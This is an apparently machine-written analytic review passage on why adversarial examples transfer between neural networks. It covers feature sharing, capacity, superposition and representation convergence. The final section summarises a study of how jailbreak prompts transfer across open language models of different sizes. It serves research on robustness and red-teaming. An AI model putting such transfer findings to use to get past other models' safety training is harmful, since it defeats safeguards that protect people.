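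There are two reasons to doubt that ordinary networks share as little as this. First, replacing cross-entropy with the other loss raised the standard surrogate's success on Xception from 10.4% to 45.9% without changing either network, so much of the poor targeted transfer in earlier work was a limitation of the attack. Second, the activation measurements are hard to compare between targets. The standard ResNet-50 gave a higher cosine in CLIP (0.529) than in VGG-16 (0.333), yet its targeted examples succeeded 0.4% of the time on CLIP and 40% of the time on VGG-16. The rise and fall of the cosine within each target as the surrogate becomes more robust is better evidence than the absolute values.

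Smoothness could instead explain that rise. Mild adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which would help an attack find a better perturbation even if the surrogate's features stayed the same. The activation test does not rule this out, because it also computes a perturbation by following the surrogate's gradient.

The same ambiguity affects *Defense That Attacks*, which attributes the strong transfer between adversarially trained networks to shared features. A relabeling experiment could help distinguish the effect of shared features from that of smoothness, since it tests what a new network can learn from the perturbations, not just whether they fool it.

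### What shared features predict about capacity

If non-robust features cause transfer, capacity matters because it determines whether a model can learn them. Adversarial examples should transfer between models that are accurate enough to have learned the same non-robust features. A model too small to learn these features should be a poor surrogate, and it should also be hard to fool with examples from larger models.

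The two-number example shows both effects. A small model that can use only the first number is right 84% of the time, compared with about 99% for a larger model that uses both. An attack on the larger model moves the image from (1, 0.2) to (0.99, −0.10), which barely changes the small model's score, from 1 to 0.99. An attack on the small model moves the same image to (0.7, 0.2), which lowers the larger model's score only from 5 to 4.7. Transfer fails in both directions because only the larger model uses the non-robust feature.

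In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, hardly any adversarial examples transferred to or from LeNet, the small and inaccurate network, which closely fits this prediction. But the prediction concerns what a network has learned, and accuracy is an imperfect measure of that. Surrogates trained with Cutmix were among the most accurate in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, yet their adversarial examples transferred worst. This may be because mixing images and labels changes which patterns a network relies on, though nobody has tested this with relabeled images.

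Architecture could also limit what a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues say that they did not mean to claim that every model learns the non-robust features in its data, and that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures. This could explain why attacks on Wu and colleagues' VGG networks transferred well within the family but poorly outside it. If so, adding capacity within a family would not give a model the features that another family uses.

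Shared non-robust features don't explain why the smaller of two equally accurate models should be the better surrogate. Two classifiers that rely heavily on the same non-robust feature have nearly the same gradient, whichever has more parameters. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on digits, however, transfer success fell as the surrogate grew from two hidden layers to eight, although accuracy stayed high. An explanation of such a drop would also have to include something that changes with size even when accuracy does not, such as a growing random part of the gradient.

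The account also does little to explain why larger targets in a family are usually harder to fool. If extra capacity only let a network learn more non-robust features, larger targets should be easier to fool. They could be harder to fool only if the extra features were more robust, or if the larger network spread its reliance over so many features that reversing a few no longer changed its prediction.

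## Diverse and converging features in larger models

A larger network may rely on a wider variety of features than a smaller one. If so, a perturbation that reverses one large model's features should miss many of another's, and transfer between models should fall as they grow. But larger networks may also learn features more similar to one another's, in which case transfer should rise.

### Features as votes

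Suppose each feature casts one vote for a class and the model predicts the class with the most votes. A small model uses 5 features, and a large one uses 15, including the same 5. An attacker must reverse at least 3 features to fool the small model and at least 8 to fool the large one. The extra features also improve accuracy. If each feature is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 5 is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 is right 95% of the time.

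An attack that reverses all 5 of the small model's features leaves the large model correct by 10 votes to 5. An attack that reverses a random 8 of the large model's features always fools the large model. It also fools the small model if at least 3 of the 8 are among the small model's 5, which happens in 3,690 of the 6,435 possible choices (57%).

Transfer is therefore easier from the large model to the small one, as it was between ResNet-101 and ResNet-18. By the same reasoning, the large model is also the better surrogate against most targets. Consider a third model that uses the 5 shared features plus some of the other 10. If it uses 9 in total, the small surrogate always fools it, because the 5 shared features are a majority, while the large surrogate fools it 62% of the time. If it uses 11, the small surrogate never fools it, and the large one fools it 66% of the time. Small surrogates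 should thus fail completely against large targets, but in Wu and colleagues' digit experiment, the smallest surrogate was the best against every target, including the network with eight hidden layers.

The example assumes that every feature is equally hard to reverse, but a real attack reverses the easiest features first. If those happened to be the 5 that the small model uses, every attack that fools the large model would also fool the small one.

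The voting model also separates two reasons a large target might be hard to fool. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for budgets of 5 and 8 reversals. When the surrogate and target are the same size, they use the same features, so the attack works as well as a white-box attack.

| Reversals allowed | Surrogate | Small target | Large target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Small | 100 | 0 |
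| 5 | Large | 17 | 0 |
| 8 | Small | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | Large | 57 | 100 |

With 5 reversals, no attack can fool the large model, so attacks from the small surrogate fail because the target is robust in general. With 8 reversals, a white-box attack always fools the large model, but attacks from the small surrogate still never do. The raw transfer rate is zero in both cases, so only the white-box rate distinguishes general robustness from resistance to the transferred attack.

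### Wider networks on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues concluded that transfer falls as capacity grows. In the voting model, this can happen if two models of the same size share most but not all of their features. Suppose two small models share 4 of their 5 features, and two large models share 12 of their 15. An attack that reverses just enough random features to fool its surrogate fools the other small model 40% of the time but the other large model only 8% of the time. The overlap is 80% in both pairs, but the attack transfers only if every feature it reverses is shared, and it reverses 8 features in the large model and 3 in the small one. If the attacker can reverse every feature of the surrogate, both attacks always transfer. In this model, then, transfer would fall with capacity only if the attacker's budget were tight.

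Mądry and colleagues tested transfer between networks with the same type of architecture and different random initial weights, which they considered probably the worst case for a defender. On handwritten digits, doubling the number of filters in both convolutional layers made standard networks only slightly more resistant to transferred examples. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. The next table gives the target's accuracy, in percent, under a seven-step attack at ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The surrogate and target had the same type of training.

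| Training | Target | Unmodified images | White-box attack | Attack from narrow surrogate | Attack from wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | Narrow | 79.4 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 65.2 |
| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 64.2 |

The paper's main evidence is the pair of wide, adversarially trained networks. The wide target kept 64.2% accuracy under the transferred attack, compared with 57.7% for the narrow target, but it was also more accurate before the attack. The transferred attack lowered the narrow target's accuracy by 21.7 points and the wide target's by 23.1, which is 27% and 26% of their original accuracy. White-box attacks lowered it by 32.3 and 37.3 points, so the transferred attack did 0.67 of the white-box damage in the narrow pair and 0.62 in the wide pair. Most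 of the wide pair's apparent resistance to transfer is therefore due to its higher accuracy before the attack.

With standard training, the result is the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. Attacks between two narrow networks reduced the target's accuracy to 6.6%, and attacks between two wide networks reduced it to 0%. The wide surrogate was more effective against both targets.

Among the adversarially trained networks, attacks worked best when the surrogate and target had the same width. They lowered the target's accuracy by 22 to 23 points when the widths matched and by 14 to 15 points when they differed, whichever network was wider. This fits the voting model, in which the small surrogate is best against the small target and the large surrogate is best against the large one. The voting model also predicts that attacks transfer more easily from the large model to the small one than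 the reverse, but there is little sign of that here after correcting for starting accuracy.

The experiment also included networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. Across all three types of training, the wide target was more accurate than the narrow one in all nine comparisons with a narrow surrogate, but in only four of nine with a wide surrogate. The paper describes the exceptions as few and close, though in one of them accuracy was 26.8% for the narrow target and zero for the wide one. Widening the target therefore helped mainly against attacks from a narrower network.

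In the table, the wide network with standard training kept 4.1% accuracy under a white-box attack but 0% under an attack from its separately trained copy. The gap was larger for one-step attacks, with 32.7% accuracy under the white-box attack and 21.3% under the transferred one. A transferred attack can do better because a white-box attack only approximates the best perturbation, and the approximation can be poor if the target's loss rises steeply near the image and then levels off. Dividing transfer success by white-box success therefore corrects for the target's general robustness only if the white-box attack is strong.

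None of these results measures how many features a network uses. Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of an adversarially trained digit network, at only one size, and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it did little more than apply a brightness threshold to each pixel. A network can therefore have far less varied features than its parameter count suggests, at least after adversarial training.

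The evidence on how the number of features grows with model size is less direct. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, cite work with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Larger language models need larger dictionaries, which suggests that they have more features. However, dictionary size does not measure how many features affect a given prediction, which is the number the voting model depends on.

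### Features packed into too few dimensions

A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving features directions that are not at right angles to one another. This is called superposition. If feature *i* has direction **v**ᵢ and activation *a*ᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the layer's state **h** is the sum of all the *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. Reading feature *j* back out of the layer gives

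$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

A hypothetical network adapted from an example by Stevinson and colleagues shows the effect. It receives three numbers, the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3, and should choose the class with the most evidence. It has only two dimensions to store the numbers in. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so class 3 has to share their dimensions, with the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The evidence (1, 0, 0) gives the state (1, 0), which scores 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2.

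The best attack toward class 2 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 changes the evidence to (0.75, 0.25, 0.35). Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but the state is now (0.5, 0.5), so classes 1 and 2 are tied, and any larger budget makes the network choose class 2. Half of this shift comes from the added evidence for class 3, which the network partly treats as evidence for class 2 and against class 1. If the network had three dimensions, one for each class, its answer could change only when the evidence favored another class.

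A second network could be identical except that class 3 has the opposite direction, (0.71, −0.71). The same perturbed input then leaves the state at (1, 0), its value before the attack, so the network still chooses class 1. The two networks have the same size and the same amount of packing, but the cosine between their best perturbations is zero.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks of the same size that solved the same kind of task, and found that transfer depended on correlations in the training data. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When neighboring classes tended to be active together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. An intermediate kind of correlation gave 33%.

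*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the link between packing and adversarial examples. It found that vulnerability more than tripled as packing began and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper is cautious about extending this result to real networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied both the width and the number of classes per dimension. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

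| Network width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More packing made the networks easier to fool at both widths. At the same packing, the wider network was more robust, except with one class per dimension, where there was no packing. This suggests that a larger target's robustness depends on how many features it adds. Going from 4 classes in 2 dimensions to 10 classes in 5 raised accuracy under attack from 75.8% to 87.2%, because packing stayed at two classes per dimension. Going from 4 classes in 2 dimensions to 15 classes in 5 lowered it to 59.0%, although the network was wider.

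ImageNet networks have a fixed number of classes, so width should help at least at the last layer. That layer computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions in ResNet-18 and from 2,048 in ResNet-101, which fits the finding that ResNet-101 is the harder target. Earlier layers have no fixed list of features, however, so a larger network may fill its extra dimensions there with additional features. Stevinson and colleagues expect packing to persist in very large models for this reason. They note that larger models tend to be more robust but that the effect is weak.

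Nominal width can also overstate how many dimensions a network uses. The researchers trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the pattern of interference between classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If stronger regularization increases packing, it might make a network easier to fool, but Demontis and colleagues found that regularized classifiers were harder to fool. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the transformer experiment measured the structure of the attacks, not their success rate.

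The packing account explains less about the size of the surrogate. A surrogate is good if its arrangement of features matches the target's, but the account doesn't predict whether a larger network would match better. Stevinson and colleagues compared small networks trained from different random weights at three sizes, keeping the packing at three classes per dimension. For the most strongly correlated data, the similarity of their arrangements fell from 0.92 with 2 dimensions to 0.88 with 10 and 0.80 with 30. For the intermediate data it fell from 0.47 to 0.25, and for uncorrelated data it stayed around 0.17. If transfer follows the arrangement, as it did in the main experiment, attacks between larger networks should transfer somewhat less often. However, these networks have a single hidden layer, and image classifiers showed no such clear pattern. When the researchers widened the layer before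 the output, agreement between separately trained transformers fell on CIFAR-10 (from 0.99 to 0.80) but rose on Tiny ImageNet (from 0.90 to 0.99).

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also tested the link in the other direction by adversarially training small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the remaining interference was about half as strong. Some of the networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, in some cases because pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in exactly opposite directions. The arrangement of features therefore affects robustness as well as transfer.

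Researchers cannot directly control packing in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoder reconstruction as a proxy. In ResNet-18s trained with four levels of adversarial training, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which suggests less packing. This is evidence that robustness reduces packing in a real network, but it does not show that packing causes vulnerability. All the networks were ResNet-18s, so the experiment does not show what happens as a network grows.

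The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that features are votes an attack must reverse. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated about 126 dictionary entries, while an image perturbed by an iterative attack activated about 351. The iterative attack seems to work largely by activating features that the image would not normally activate. A one-step attack activated only 128 entries there, which is a reason to expect the number of features to matter differently for the two types of attack.

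### Whether larger models converge

The opposing account is that larger models become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that deep networks are converging on a common representation, or way of placing inputs in the space of their internal activations. It reports that vision models and language models measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. It hypothesizes that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

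If that is right, large models should share a growing proportion of the features they use. In the voting model, an attack that reverses just enough features to fool one 15-feature model also fools another 8% of the time when they share 12 features, 47% when they share 14, and always when they share all 15. Convergence could therefore have little effect on transfer at first, then raise it sharply once the models share nearly all their features.

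The hypothesis has attracted several criticisms since 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, partly because larger models are wider. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score from 0 to 1, compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. If both sets are independent random numbers with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, the expected score is roughly *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *d*/*n*. Two unrelated representations therefore score about 0.2 when they have a quarter as many dimensions as inputs, and about 0.5 when they have equal numbers of each. Real activations are less evenly spread across dimensions than random numbers, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width.

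The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs, so that the two models' activations no longer correspond, and recomputing the final score each time. They subtract the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from the original score, then rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1. Suppose a wide pair of models scores 0.5 and its shuffled scores have a 95th percentile of 0.4, while a narrow pair scores 0.3 and its shuffled scores have a 95th percentile of 0.1. The corrected scores are 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, so the narrow pair is more similar.

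They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they see no systematic increase with size in the corrected scores. Neighbor overlap measures how often two models agree on which 10 inputs are closest to a given input, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. With 1,024 inputs, chance agreement is only about 1% at any width, so there is little to correct.

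Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them. They also compared video models with language models and found that overlap rose with the size of the language model only if the video model was large enough. A small model seems to limit the agreement regardless of the other model's size. If transfer follows representation similarity, it should be high between two large models, but enlarging only one model in a pair should not increase it.

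Other critics question what the similarity scores mean. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a higher average CKA between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). It attributes a substantial part of the similarity to their shared transformer architecture. The width effect that Gröger and colleagues describe could also account for some of the untrained models' score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the similarity fully, because representations also depend on the data used to compare the models.

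Even neighbor overlap is open to dispute. It falls sharply when researchers test on more inputs, and some have taken this to mean that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the measure, because a fixed number of neighbors covers a shorter distance when the inputs are more densely spaced, which makes the test stricter. The paper also argues that the conflicting studies use different criteria for agreement, some more demanding than others. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that global and local scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them does not by itself show that convergence is local.

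These disputes matter for transfer because an attack depends on directions and distances. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of the simple networks they study have the same best perturbations if the networks' feature arrangements differ only by a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, and Gröger and colleagues did not find agreement that strong. Two models can place the same nearest neighbors around each input but differ in which direction leads to another class. The comparisons also use ordinary inputs, whereas an attack moves to inputs that ordinary data do not contain. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so weaker agreement might still allow a good deal of transfer.

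The other two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred better between wide networks with standard training than between narrow ones, as expected if larger models converge. But on digits, they found that the gradients of separately trained networks became much less correlated after training on one-step adversarial examples. Since a change in training can undo the effect, size alone cannot be driving models toward a common gradient.

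### Similarity and transfer in language models

The most direct test of whether representation similarity predicts transfer comes from language models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 openly available models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. Unlike image perturbations, they are not limited to a small numerical budget and need not come from a gradient.

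To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each instruction, at a layer four fifths of the way through the model. In each model, they found the 100 other instructions with the closest activations to each instruction. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbor links they share divided by the number that appear in either. If an instruction has neighbors B and C in one model and B and D in another, the models share one link out of three. Two unrelated models would score about 0.005, and scores rarely exceeded 0.5. Because the instructions were harmless, the score does not simply measure whether two models refuse the same requests.

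To measure transfer, the study used a fixed public set of jailbreak prompts and had another model rate how harmful and useful each answer was. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average rating over ten answers, and it counted as successful on the target if the best of ten answers passed a threshold. The transfer score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict success on the target.

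Model pairs with highly similar representations never had a low transfer score, but some pairs with low similarity had high scores. Similar representations therefore seem sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Transfer also improved when the researchers made some pairs of models more similar, which is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison across pairs.

The relationship was much tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it strengthens with scale. Their interpretation rests on only six models, three of which are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Six models make 15 distinct pairs, and four of those pairs are within the same family. Versions of one model are likely to resemble each other and share weaknesses because of their common origin, so a few such pairs could produce much of the trend.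 The full set of 380 pairs also counts each pair in both directions, so only 190 are distinct.

If larger models converge, two large models should be more alike than two small ones, and attacks should transfer between them more often. Similarity predicts transfer better among the six largest models, but that could be true even if those models were no more alike on average and attacks transferred between them no more often.

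The study cannot show the effect of a size gap either, because the researchers averaged the transfer scores for the two directions of each pair. For example, a pair that scored 0.85 from the large model to the small one and 0.55 in the other direction would average 0.70, the same as a pair that scored 0.70 both ways. The researchers averaged the scores because their similarity measure is symmetric and gives only one value per pair. Like the angle between two gradients, such a measure cannot explain why transfer is easier in one direction than the other.

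The transfer score helps separate a target's general robustness from its resistance to transferred attacks. It compares prompts that succeeded on the target with prompts that failed, so a target that resists almost every prompt can still have a high score if the few that work were strong on the source. A raw success rate would make the same target look resistant to transfer. However, the score does not measure how many attacks succeed, so transferred prompts can succeed far more often on one target than on another with the same score.
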